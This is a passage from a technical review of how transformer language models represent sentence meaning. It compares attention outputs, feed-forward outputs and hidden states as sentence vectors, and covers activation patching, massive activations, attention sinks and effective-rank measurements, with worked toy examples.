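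This vector is the average of four head outputs that the model keeps separate, so the model never computes it. Averaging can erase what distinguishes those outputs. If the two heads in the toy case share a value head, averaging their weights gives "man" and "dog" 0.5 each in both sentences, so the two sentence vectors become identical and their cosine rises from 0.22 to 1. An average over all 32 heads would blur the differences even more.

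AlignedWVA, by contrast, takes the model's actual attention output, which uses all 32 sets of weights. On Qwen3, moving from WVA to AlignedWVA restores the separate weights, widens the vector from 1,024 to 4,096 numbers and applies $W_O$. On LLaMA-2, the same step only applies $W_O$, and the gain is at most half a point. Unless the projection matters far more in Qwen3, most of Qwen3's 11-point gain must come from the restored weights or the greater width. Joining Qwen3's 32 head outputs without applying $W_O$ would show how much the projection itself adds.

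Width is probably the smaller factor. Plain VA also has only 1,024 numbers on Qwen3, yet it averages 51.59, less than a point below its 52.25 on LLaMA-2 with 4,096. WVA with PromptEOL has 1,024 numbers too but scores 45.02, so the averaged attention weights are the more likely cause of its low score.

On STS, the projection step adds less on Qwen3 (4.9 points with PromptEOL and 1.1 with FutureEOL), and on LLaMA-2 it lowers scores by 0.7 and 1.3 points, respectively. With PromptEOL on LLaMA-2, WVA averages 78.70 on the three sets, compared with 77.96 for AlignedWVA and 76.27 for the final hidden state. In that model, attention produces the advantage over the hidden state before $W_O$ writes to the residual stream.

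## What feed-forward layers add to meaning

Feed-forward sublayers hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer layer. Yet the cumulative feed-forward output $F_L$ never ranked first in the 70 comparisons by Zheng and colleagues, who did not test why. Experiments that alter feed-forward outputs while a model is running, however, show that these sublayers help build the meanings of words. The two findings are compatible when we consider at which token the feed-forward sublayers do this work.

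### One token through the sublayer

Let $x$ be the normalised vector that enters the sublayer. In LLaMA-2 7B, $W_1$ widens it from 4,096 numbers to 11,008, each of which is the dot product of $x$ with one column of $W_1$, written $k_i$. The function $\phi$ then suppresses some of them. (The simplest choice, ReLU, sets every negative number to zero.) The results $c_i$ are the inner activations. Finally, $W_2$ projects back to 4,096 numbers by adding up its rows $s_i$, each multiplied by its activation:

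$$c_i = \phi(x\cdot k_i), \qquad f = \sum_i c_i\, s_i$$

Suppose a sublayer has only two inner activations and its input is $x = (1, 0, 2)$. If $k_1 = (1, 0, 0.5)$ and $k_2 = (-1, 1, 0)$, their dot products with $x$ are 2 and −1, which ReLU turns into 2 and 0. If $s_1 = (0, 1, 1)$ and $s_2 = (3, 0, 0)$, then $s_2$ adds nothing and the output is $2s_1 = (0, 2, 2)$.

LLaMA and Qwen models multiply in a second dot product, with a vector $g_i$ from the gating matrix:

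$$c_i = (x\cdot g_i)\;\mathrm{Swish}(x\cdot k_i), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Because of the product, an activation can be large only if $x$ contains both what $g_i$ responds to and what $k_i$ responds to. This lets the sublayer react to combinations, which a single matrix cannot do.

### The key-value memory account

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpret the formula as describing a memory. Each $k_i$ is a key that detects a pattern in the text so far, and each $s_i$ is the value stored under that key. These keys and values are separate from those in attention, so calling $s_i$ a "stored vector" helps avoid confusion.

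They tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, a graduate student looked for patterns in the 25 sentence beginnings that activated the key most, and found at least one. In the lower layers the patterns were often superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, shared topics such as television shows became more common.

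To interpret the stored vectors, Geva and colleagues multiplied them by the output vectors of the vocabulary, as a model does with its final hidden state. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the word that followed the key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing.

A second study, by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what one stored vector does to the prediction. With $u_w$ for the output vector of word $w$, and leaving out the final normalisation,

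$$p(w \mid h + c_i s_i) \;\propto\; \exp(h\cdot u_w)\,\exp(c_i\, s_i\cdot u_w)$$

Adding the stored vector therefore multiplies each word's weight by its own factor, $e^{c_i s_i\cdot u_w}$. If $c_i = 2$ and $s_i\cdot u_w = 0.7$, the factor is $e^{1.4}$, or about 4.

Annotators then examined the 30 words that each sampled vector favoured most. The table shows, for GPT-2 and the Wikipedia model, the share of these words that belonged to a recognisable concept, such as drinks or pronouns.

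| Vector | GPT-2 | Wikipedia model |
|---|---|---|
| Single stored vector | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Whole feed-forward output | 11.8% | 19.7% |
| Whole output, counting function words and punctuation | 46% | 39.4% |

A single stored vector often promotes a coherent group of words. The feed-forward output $f$ is the sum of all these vectors, and it keeps little of that coherence except for groups of words like "the" and "of". This matters for $F_L$ because it adds up whole outputs.

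Later work kept the formula but dropped the idea of a table with one entry per fact. Even in the 2020 study, a typical text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 memories, and in at least 68% of cases the word ranked highest by the whole output was not ranked highest by any single memory. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found that most of the output in newer models also comes from many small contributions. When they kept only the ten largest inner activations, these explained 24% of the variance in the output of a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, and 16% in Gemma-2 2B.

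The main comparison was with sparse autoencoders, extra networks that researchers train to split a model's vectors into separate, readable features. The feed-forward sublayer's activations did about as well as the autoencoders on a standard set of interpretability tests. One test measures how well a few features can predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment. On Llama-3.1 8B, the feed-forward activations scored 0.876 and the sparse autoencoder 0.879. But a model with random weights reached 0.837, so this test is weak evidence of what the activations gained from training.

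### Pooling queries, keys, values and inner activations

Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of inner activations from LLaMA-2 7B as sentence vectors. They averaged each kind over tokens and layers, without a prompt, and scored it on their 14 MTEB tasks. The value scores exactly match those from their run over the second half of the layers, so the other signals presumably come from the same layers. The averages for each kind of task are calculated from their scores on the individual tasks.

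| Signal | Dimensions | All 14 tasks | STS | Retrieval | Clustering | Classification | Reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention values | 4,096 | 50.94 | 65.8 | 40.1 | 29.7 | 62.8 | 59.1 |
| Feed-forward inner activations | 11,008 | 45.49 | 58.2 | 32.9 | 29.4 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| Queries | 4,096 | 37.10 | 58.0 | 8.6 | 21.8 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Keys | 4,096 | 37.08 | 59.2 | 7.3 | 20.6 | 52.3 | 50.4 |

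Inner activations come second overall and almost tie with values on clustering. On STS they do no better than queries and keys, despite having nearly three times as many dimensions.

Normalisation may account for much of the lead that values have over raw hidden states on STS. Averaged over the same layers, raw hidden states score only 34.3 on the three STS sets. Queries, keys, values and inner activations all come from normalised hidden states, and the weakest of them scores 58.0. This would leave about 7 points of the lead that are particular to values. The four signals also pass through learned matrices, which could contribute to the gain. Normalisation clearly isn't enough on retrieval, where queries and keys do worse than raw hidden states.

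These results are all for the inner activations $c_i$, before $W_2$ projects them to the feed-forward output $f$, so they don't measure $f$ or its sum $F_L$. This projection can make different sentences look alike. Suppose one sentence activates only the first memory and another only the second. Their inner activations, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, have a cosine of 0. If the stored vectors are $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, perhaps because both promote common function words, the outputs have a cosine of 0.8.

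Averaging over layers has the opposite effect. Inner activations, like value vectors, have no common coordinates across layers, so averaging them mixes unrelated memories. Feed-forward outputs don't have this problem. The prompt and pooling also differ, since Zheng and colleagues read $F_L$ from the last token of a PromptEOL prompt. Either inner activations or $F_L$ could be a fair read-out point even if the other is a poor one.

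### Activation patching on split words

Scores like these show what one can read from a vector. To find out what a component contributes to the computation, researchers intervene in it. Activation patching uses two inputs that lead to different results:

1. Run the model on the first input, the source, and save the output of one component at one token.
2. Run the model on the second input, the target, but replace that component's output with the saved one.
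3. Let the model finish as usual and measure how far its result has moved towards that of the source.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used the method to study how a model assembles a word from pieces. In their main experiments, they take words that LLaMA-2 7B normally reads as one token and split them artificially, for instance "poor" into "po" and "or". If the model puts the pieces together, its vector at the last piece should resemble its vector for the intact word. They measure the cosine similarity between the two vectors two layers before the end of the model. It is 0.91 for "po|or", which counts as a success, and 0.48 for "err|or", which counts as a failure.

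The design depends on pairs of words that share a piece, one successful and one failed. "Fo|lder" and "fo|od" share the first piece. Attention at the second piece collects nearly the same content from "fo" in both words, so a difference in outcome must come from the second piece and what the model does with it. "Po|or" and "err|or" share the second piece, so the difference must come from the first piece, and attention must carry that information to the second.

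The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes. With $S$ for the cosine to the intact form of the source word,

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{S_{\text{patched}} - S_{\text{target}}}{S_{\text{source}} - S_{\text{target}}}$$

For pairs that share the second piece, patching the attention output of layer 1 raises the average cosine from 0.44 to 0.69. This closes 53% of the gap to successful words, which average 0.91. Patching a feed-forward output closes at most 28% of the gap, at layer 2. Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.

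The result reverses for pairs that share the first piece. Patching the layer-1 feed-forward output closes 53% of the gap, and patching the attention output closes 1%. The two attention outputs are almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, so swapping them changes little.

Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings a hint about the first piece and the feed-forward sublayer combines it with the second. A gated activation that responds to "po" and "or" together could do this. The patches also change what the model predicts. In pairs that share the first piece, the failed word leads to the same next token as the intact source word in 1.9% of cases. The feed-forward patch raises this to 26.8%, compared with 64.0% for successful words. A patch from an unrelated word reaches 2.9%.

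Some of the feed-forward effect may not come from composition. The pieces "lder" and "od" differ, and the saved output may simply carry information about "lder". Patching in the output from another word ending in "lder" would show how much of the 53% depends on the whole word.

Setting the layer-1 feed-forward output to zero at the second piece lowers the cosine of successful words from 0.95 to 0.78, and removing the layer-0 output lowers it by a similar amount. After layer 3, removing any single feed-forward output leaves the cosine above 0.93. Most of the 32 outputs summed in $F_L$ therefore have little individual effect on the cosine.

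Busigin and Pinter also multiplied the layer-1 output by factors from 0 to 4. The cosine rose smoothly up to a factor of 1 and then declined. They think this rules out the sublayer looking up a discrete entry. It doesn't, because the scaling happens after any lookup. Adding more and more of a fixed vector changes the cosine gradually, however the sublayer produced it. Changing the sublayer's input in small steps would be a better test.

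The division of labour held in all twelve models tested. It took one to five layers in models that encode relative position by rotating queries and keys, as LLaMA does, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position. The method covers only words with a single-token form, so it leaves out the rare words and names that tokenizers always split. It also doesn't test how a model combines words into a sentence.

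### Drug classes in early layers

Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, studied longer expressions. They asked Llama-3.1 8B and OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical model, which of two compounds belongs to a given class. The right answer is ergotamine when the class is "vasoconstrictor agents" and the other compound when it is "bronchoconstrictor agents". They ran the second question with outputs patched in from the first, then measured how far the preference between the two answers moved back towards the first question's preference. A score of 1 means that the patch fully restores it.

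Patching the feed-forward output of one layer had almost no effect, so Khwaja and colleagues patched about ten neighbouring layers at once. Early layers (0 to 10) had a strong effect at the tokens that name the class. The largest effect at these tokens averaged 0.76, close to the 0.80 at the last token of the prompt. It came from tokens in the middle of the name, whereas earlier research on factual knowledge had found the strongest effects at the name's last token.

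So the outputs of early feed-forward layers at the words of a question carry information that the answer depends on. The study didn't include a comparable test of attention outputs, so its results don't show which kind of sublayer matters more.

Khwaja and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell opposite classes apart, such as drugs that activate a receptor and drugs that block it. Classifiers trained on single tokens did poorly, but those trained on the sum over all tokens of the class name were almost perfect. They infer that the model spreads the meaning of a drug class over several tokens.

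However, the sums were just as easy to classify before the first layer, which suggests a simpler explanation. In Llama models, a token's embedding doesn't depend on its position, so the embeddings of "adrenergic alpha-agonists" add up to the same vector in every prompt. The classifier therefore had to separate only two fixed vectors, which it could do for any two names made of different tokens. Single tokens are harder to classify because the two names share several of them. The patching results are better evidence about meaning.

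### Needed for meaning, but hard to read

Three attention heads in layer 1 account for most of the attention effect in the split-word experiment. Their output is necessary for building the word but represents it poorly, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 to the embedding of the intact word.

Something similar can happen to feed-forward outputs across a sentence. In the 70 comparisons, $F_L$ sums only the feed-forward outputs at the prompt's last token, the quotation mark. The outputs that turn "po" and "or" into "poor" are at a different token. They can reach the quotation mark only through attention, as part of the value vectors it collects, so they count towards $A_L$. Feed-forward sublayers at the words of the sentence therefore probably help make $A_L$ a good sentence vector.

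None of these studies ran the direct test, which is to remove early feed-forward outputs at those words and score $A_L$ on STS again. If the score fell sharply, sentence meaning would be easiest to read in $A_L$, but the model would produce it partly in the feed-forward sublayers.

### Why the feed-forward sum might rank last

It is unclear what the feed-forward sublayers write at the quotation mark, and why it matches human ratings so badly. One possible explanation is that their outputs represent single words or tokens. A feed-forward sublayer has no access to other tokens, but by the later layers attention has already moved information about the sentence to the quotation mark, so the sublayer could process sentence meaning there. The low STS score of averaged inner activations is consistent with the word-level explanation but doesn't test it. Averaging $f$ and $a$ over the same tokens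 and comparing them would be a first step toward testing it.

Next-word promotion has more evidence. Under PromptEOL, two sentences with nearly the same meaning can lead to different one-word answers. Suppose attention gives two such sentences the vectors $(3, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$, which have a cosine of 0.92. The feed-forward sublayers then add $(2, 0)$ to the first, to promote one word, and $(0, 2)$ to the second, to promote another. The resulting hidden states are $(5, 2)$ and $(2, 5)$, with a cosine of 0.69, while the two feed-forward sums have a cosine of 0. The order is the same as on STS, with attention first, the hidden state second and the feed-forward sum last.

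Real models show parts of this pattern. Geva and colleagues found in 2022 that the largest feed-forward contributions mostly raise the leading candidates rather than lower the others. In the 2020 study, Geva and colleagues checked 100 cases in which the last feed-forward sublayer changed the model's top word. In 66 of them, the new word was far from the old one in meaning, as with "people" and "same". Zhu and colleagues found that the last feed-forward sublayer of Qwen2.5-VL turns the hidden state towards the predicted word. But these results concern single sublayers or the hidden state, mostly in the last layer. Leaving the last few layers out of $F_L$ would show whether they make it worse at carrying sentence meaning.

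In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Eisenstadt, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect when a model is about to copy earlier text. The classifiers worked better on vectors taken after the attention sublayer than on those from the feed-forward sublayer. Copying relies on attention, so the result is only weak evidence about sentence meaning.

The size of the vectors could also matter. If a few feed-forward outputs are much larger than the rest, they determine the direction of the sum, whatever the others contain. In the last two layers of the Wikipedia model, a few extreme contributions dominated the output, and annotators found concepts for fewer than 4% of its highest-scoring words. Scaling every $f_l$ to the same length before adding them would test this on $F_L$, but Zheng and colleagues do not report trying this.

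Erasure alone, by contrast, can't explain the low rank of $F_L$. If the feed-forward sublayers only subtracted the same fraction of what attention had added in every sentence, $F_L$ would always be the same negative multiple of $A_L$. Multiplying both vectors in a pair by the same negative number leaves their cosine unchanged, so $F_L$ would score exactly as well as $A_L$. Its low scores mean that the feed-forward sublayers either add something of their own at the last token or remove different things from different sentences.

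## How vector size and spread distort cosine similarity

A feed-forward output can lower a vector's STS score without removing any meaning from it. Larger components of a vector count more in cosine similarity, so a large component unrelated to the sentence can outweigh the part that carries its meaning.

Suppose that the attention parts of three sentence vectors are $x=(1,0)$, $y=(0.6,0.8)$ and $z=(0,1)$. Sentence $y$ is closer to $x$ than $z$ is. Now let the feed-forward sublayers add a third coordinate that carries no meaning:

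| Third coordinate of x, y and z | cos(x, y) | cos(x, z) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2, 2 and 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 2, 0.5 and 2 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

In the second row both cosines rise but their order stays the same, so Spearman correlation doesn't change. In the third row the cosine for $z$ becomes higher than the cosine for $y$, even though the first two coordinates, which carry all the meaning, haven't changed.

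To see when this happens, scale each vector so that its meaningful part has length 1, and let $s$ be the length of the shared part on that scale. If the meaningful parts have the cosine $c$, the full vectors have the cosine

$$\cos = \frac{c + s_x s_y}{\sqrt{(1+s_x^2)(1+s_y^2)}}$$

If $s$ is the same for every sentence, this becomes $(c+s^2)/(1+s^2)$, which rises with $c$ and so preserves every ranking. Variation in $s$ can distort the rankings. With $s_x=2$ and $s_y=0.5$, two sentences with identical meaning have a cosine of 0.80, the same as two unrelated sentences with $s=2$ each.

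Since $s$ is a ratio, it can vary even if the shared part has a fixed length $S$. When $S$ is much longer than the meaningful parts $x'$ and $y'$,

$$1-\cos \approx \frac{\lVert x'-y'\rVert^2}{2S^2}$$

The cosine then ranks pairs by the distance between their meaningful parts, so their lengths matter again.

### Massive activations

Real decoders have shared components far larger than 2. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave these components their name and defines one as a hidden-state entry that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median entry. In LLaMA-2 7B, a short text produced about 40,000 entries at one layer, with a median size of 0.2. The four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. In this model, massive activations always occur in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

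Massive activations hardly depend on the text, so they carry almost no information about the sentence. Over 100 texts, the largest one averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. The model needs them as constants. Setting them to zero where they first appear cut its average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their averages left it at 68.94%.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the huge values mainly to feed-forward sublayers. One or two early sublayers write the values, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the model, and a few late sublayers cancel them by adding nearly the same values with the opposite sign. In LLaMA-2 7B, the feed-forward sublayer of layer 2 writes them and that of layer 31 cancels them. In Qwen3 8B, they are written in layer 7 and cancelled in the last two of 36 layers.

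For the affected coordinates, the early sublayer acts as an amplifier. With $u$ for its normalised input, its output is roughly

$$f_k \approx \lambda_k\,(u\cdot r)^2$$

where $r$ is a trigger direction that these coordinates share and $\lambda_k$ is very large. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text and turns it towards $r$. In seven LLaMA and Qwen models, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a simpler trigger. It finds that massive activations appear once a single coordinate of the sublayer's input passes a threshold.

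One such token can dominate an average. If the two largest entries in LLaMA-2 7B both belong to the first token, its vector has a length of about 3,000. An ordinary token vector, with 4,096 entries of perhaps 0.3 each, has a length of about 20. If, for simplicity, all the other token vectors in a sentence point the same way, perpendicular to the first, then $s$ is $3{,}000/(9\times 20)$, or about 17, in a sentence of 10 tokens, and about 5 in a sentence of 30.

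Two sentences of 10 and 30 tokens now have a cosine of 0.991, even if the rest of their content points in exactly the same direction. Two unrelated sentences of 10 tokens each have a higher cosine, 0.996, because they are equally long.

### Attention sinks and their small values

A token with massive activations usually also becomes an attention sink, a token that attracts a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Normalisation links the two by shrinking the first token's vector to the same length as every other. Because a few coordinates dominate that vector, the result is almost identical in every text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports the same collapse onto one direction after a single layer. The first token's key is therefore nearly constant too, and many heads have queries that match it. In LLaMA-2 7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that most attention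 from layer 3 onwards goes to the tokens with massive activations.

Attention sinks can also form without very large activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, normalising each sublayer's output as well as its input cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of attention sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. Gemma 2 uses this extra normalisation, so the first token should distort a plain average of its hidden states less.

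*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that sink tokens have value vectors of almost zero length. A head with nothing useful to add can therefore leave the residual stream almost unchanged by putting most of its weight on the sink.

The first token's hidden state is so long that it dominates an average of raw hidden states, but the token adds almost nothing to an average of value vectors. Normalisation removes the extra length, and $W_V$ then shrinks the normalised vector to almost zero.

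Attention outputs benefit too, provided that the sink's value is close to zero. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the sink and 0.1 to the sentence. If the sink's value is zero, the output is a shorter copy of the sentence's content and points in the same direction. If the sink's value is instead a fixed vector half as long as the content and perpendicular to it, the sink's part of the output is $0.45/0.1 = 4.5$ times as long as the content's part. In a text where the sink gets a weight of only 0.5, the ratio is $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$. If the two texts had identical content, their outputs would have a cosine of 0.63.

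Some of this probably happens in real models. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that sink tokens add nearly constant terms to attention outputs, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the strength of sinks in the middle and late layers varies with the prompt. $A_L$ therefore also has a shared component, and its advantage over $h_L$ would depend on that component being smaller or steadier than the one in $h_L$.

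### How much of the gap comes from one token

Zhang and colleagues' scores for single test sets, all measured without a prompt, roughly show how much the first token hurts averaged hidden states. The first and third rows for each model use the same layers.

| Model and average | STS17 | SICK-R | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, hidden states | 44.17 | 46.46 | 12.33 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, last layer, position-weighted | 63.91 | 57.52 | 58.01 |
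| LLaMA-2 7B, values | 75.37 | 61.92 | 63.03 |
| Qwen3 8B, hidden states | 64.11 | 42.54 | 28.06 |
| Qwen3 8B, last layer, position-weighted | 51.10 | 44.17 | 34.08 |
| Qwen3 8B, values | 76.28 | 62.98 | 63.24 |

In LLaMA-2, the second row should largely avoid the problem because the feed-forward sublayer of layer 31 has already cancelled the massive activations, and position weighting gives the first token the smallest weight. This row closes 90% of the gap between hidden states and values on STS-B, 72% on SICK-R and 63% on STS17. These figures make the first token the most likely main cause of the gap, though they don't isolate its effect because the layer and the weighting both change.

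Results across test sets are consistent with this explanation. LLaMA-2's averaged hidden states score 46 on SICK-R and only 12 on STS-B, while its value vectors score about the same on both. SICK-R consists of short descriptions of pictures and videos, whereas STS-B mixes captions with news and forum posts, so its sentences probably vary more in length. A first token whose influence depends on sentence length should therefore distort similarity more on STS-B.

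The Qwen3 results are harder to interpret. Moving to the last layer closes only 17% of the gap on STS-B, and it lowers the STS17 score by 13 points. Either the first token matters less in this model or the last layer introduces other problems. The second explanation has some support, because the last token's unprompted final hidden state scores 28.53 on STS-B in Qwen3, compared with 45.72 in LLaMA-2. Averaging the same layers of Qwen3 without the first token would settle the question.

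Massive activations at the first token can't directly explain the 61 wins for $A_L$ under PromptEOL, because Zheng and colleagues read all three vectors from the last token, a quotation mark. In some models, including Mistral 7B and Phi-2, massive activations also occur at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" or "of", so the quotation mark is worth checking for them too.

Outlier features, which are coordinates that are fairly large at many tokens, are a better candidate for the last token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found ten in LLaMA-2 7B, using a definition that requires values above 6 at more than 6% of tokens and in a quarter of the layers. None of the ten is a coordinate with massive activations. Ten entries of 6 alone would give a vector a length of about 19, close to that of an ordinary token vector by the estimate above. If the quotation mark has these features, a random draw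 of coordinates could include many or few of them, which may also help explain the low scores in DySem's random-coordinate control.

Averaging attention outputs over all tokens could let the first token affect the result again. In Qwen2.5 7B, the last layer's attention sublayer does part of the cancelling, so for the first token, $A_L$ should contain a very large entry and $F_L$ an equally large one with the opposite sign. The good results for $A_L$ at the last token may not carry over to mean pooling in this model.

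### Compression valleys

In many decoders, the token vectors of a text seem to collapse into very few directions in the middle layers and spread out again towards the end. Researchers call this a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one token with a very large vector is enough to produce it.

They stack the token vectors of a text as the rows of a matrix and calculate its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. The share of the strongest direction is $p_1 = \sigma_1^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$, one measure of anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to crowd around a single direction. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, $R$ the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the others line up with the first.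 Then

$$p_1 \ge \frac{M/R + \alpha}{M/R + 1}$$

If one vector has length 3,000 and the other 19 have length 20, $M/R$ is $9{,}000{,}000/7{,}600$, or about 1,184. The strongest direction then has a share of at least 99.9%, even if the other 19 vectors all point in different directions.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed that the first token is the cause by removing the first layer's feed-forward output at that token only in LLaMA-3 8B. The entropy of the singular values then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02 bits in the middle layers, and the attention sinks disappeared. In other models they had to remove several such outputs. They also found valleys, sinks and massive activations together in models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

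A valley is weak evidence that the model compresses the meaning of a sentence in its middle layers, because the measurement mostly reflects the length of one token's vector. It also compares tokens within a text, whereas STS compares one text with another.

### The effective rank of attention and feed-forward outputs

Attention outputs also occupy fewer directions than feed-forward outputs when extreme tokens are left out. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this with the effective rank:

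$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big)$$

If a set of vectors spreads equally along $m$ directions, its effective rank is $m$. If one direction dominates, it is close to 1.

They collected 10 million token vectors of each kind, subtracted the average, and left out vectors with extreme lengths. In most of their comparisons, attention outputs had an effective rank of around 60% of the available dimensions, while feed-forward outputs and the residual stream were near 90%. These are the figures for three layers of LLaMA-3.1 8B, counted from zero and out of 4,096 dimensions:

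| Layer | Attention output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 (57%) | 3,664 (89%) |
| 15 | 2,506 (61%) | 3,611 (88%) |
| 23 | 2,654 (65%) | 3,634 (89%) |

The model also uses fewer directions of the attention output than of the feed-forward output. At layer 15, Wang and colleagues replaced each kind of vector with its projection onto its strongest directions and measured how well the model still predicted text. To recover more than 99% of the performance lost by removing the vectors entirely, they had to keep 39.1% of the directions for attention outputs and 95.3% for feed-forward outputs. Much of the narrowing in attention outputs comes from the output projection, which further compresses the joined head outputs.

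Attention outputs could match human ratings better because they are more concentrated, if feed-forward outputs mostly add variation unrelated to meaning in all the other directions. But a low effective rank can equally mean that a few irrelevant directions dominate every cosine, so concentration alone doesn't explain the better match. Effective rank also doesn't capture components shared by all the vectors, because subtracting the average removes them.

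It also does not measure $A_L$, because it describes tokens of all kinds at single layers, while $A_L$ adds up outputs from every layer. If one layer writes only along $(1,0)$ and the next only along $(0,1)$, each has an effective rank of 1, but their sum can use both directions. The effective rank of $A_L$, $F_L$ and $h_L$ over a set of PromptEOL sentences would be more relevant.

The 90% figure for the residual stream also has exceptions. In the middle layer of Qwen3 8B, the stream has an effective rank of only 2,000 on GitHub code, compared with 2,410 for attention outputs. In Qwen3 4B, on general text, the stream's rank is 990, compared with 1,122 for attention outputs. A few strong directions may dominate the stream in these models. Qwen3 8B is also among the models where attention outputs beat final hidden states most clearly on STS, which fits the idea that those directions distort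 cosine similarity. But this connection is only a guess, because the ranks come from middle layers and the STS scores from the last layer.

### Sublayers that widen and narrow the stream

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, found that attention increases the effective rank of the residual stream and feed-forward outputs reduce it, which seems to conflict with the first measurement.

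Eliasof worked with one prompt at a time. Let $\tilde H$ hold the hidden states of its tokens after subtracting their average. The token covariance map is

$$C = \frac{1}{d}\,\tilde H\tilde H^{\top}$$

where each entry shows how two tokens vary together. The effective rank of $C$ falls to a minimum inside the model and rises again later. At this minimum, attention raised the rank by 5.4% on average and the feed-forward sublayer lowered it by 6.6%. The directions were the same for Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B on all three of the multiple-choice benchmarks used.

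The two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues asked how many directions the outputs themselves use across millions of tokens. Eliasof asked what adding an output does to the spread of the stream within one prompt. An output that uses a single direction can widen the stream if that direction was empty before, and an output that uses many can narrow it by reinforcing the strongest one. A toy case with four tokens shows both effects:

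| Token | Stream | After attention | After feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 2) | (12, 3) |
| 2 | (4, 0) | (4, −2) | (12, −3) |
| 3 | (−4, 0) | (−4, 2) | (−12, 3) |
| 4 | (−4, 0) | (−4, −2) | (−12, −3) |
| Effective rank | 1 | 1.65 | 1.25 |

The attention outputs, $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$, use only one direction and have an effective rank of 1. The feed-forward outputs, such as $(8, 1)$ and $(8, -1)$, use two and have an effective rank of 1.08. Yet attention widens the stream and the feed-forward sublayer narrows it. (The toy figures use squared singular values, as Eliasof does. Wang and colleagues use unsquared ones, which give higher ranks, so numbers from the two studies aren't comparable.)

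Massive activations may also be involved. In Qwen2.5 7B, Eliasof's minimum comes after the fourth layer, where Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the first feed-forward sublayer that produces them. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Eliasof did not exclude extreme vectors. However, the first massive activation should cut the rank by far more than 7%, so most of the collapse had probably already happened when Eliasof measured these changes.

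Eliasof also repeated the analysis after rescaling every token vector to the same length, and a minimum inside the model remained in 91% of cases, compared with almost 100% before. This doesn't rule out massive activations, because the analysis subtracted the averages before rescaling. In a prompt of 100 tokens, a first token of length 3,000 adds a vector of length 30 to the average. Subtracting that average adds a vector of the same length, but in the opposite direction, to every other token. An ordinary token vector has a length of only about 20, so the added vector is the larger of the two. Rescaling afterwards changes only the length of their sum, so it can't remove the added vector.

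### Separating geometry from content

If an STS score is low only because irrelevant parts of the vector are too large, a fixed correction should raise it. There are several corrections, each of which removes a different kind of distortion.

Centring subtracts the average sentence vector $\mu$, ideally calculated on separate sentences. This completely removes a constant component, such as the coordinate of 2 in the second row of the opening example, but not the variation in the third row. Centring alone isn't enough for massive activations, because a standard deviation of 141 is still about seven times the length of an ordinary token vector.

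Standardising goes further and divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation across sentences. One wild coordinate then counts no more than any of the other 4,095. This works less well when the disturbance runs along a direction that mixes many coordinates. Whitening handles that case by equalising the variance in all directions:

$$x_w = (x-\mu)\,\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the sentence vectors. Whitening has a useful property for comparing read-out points. If two kinds of centred vector differ only by an invertible matrix $B$, their whitened dot products are identical, because

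$$(xB)\,(B^{\top}\Sigma B)^{-1}\,(yB)^{\top} = x\,\Sigma^{-1}y^{\top}$$

In LLaMA-2 7B, if $W_V$ is invertible, one layer's averaged values would score exactly the same after whitening as the averaged normalised hidden states they are computed from. Any difference that remains after whitening can't come from linear stretching alone.

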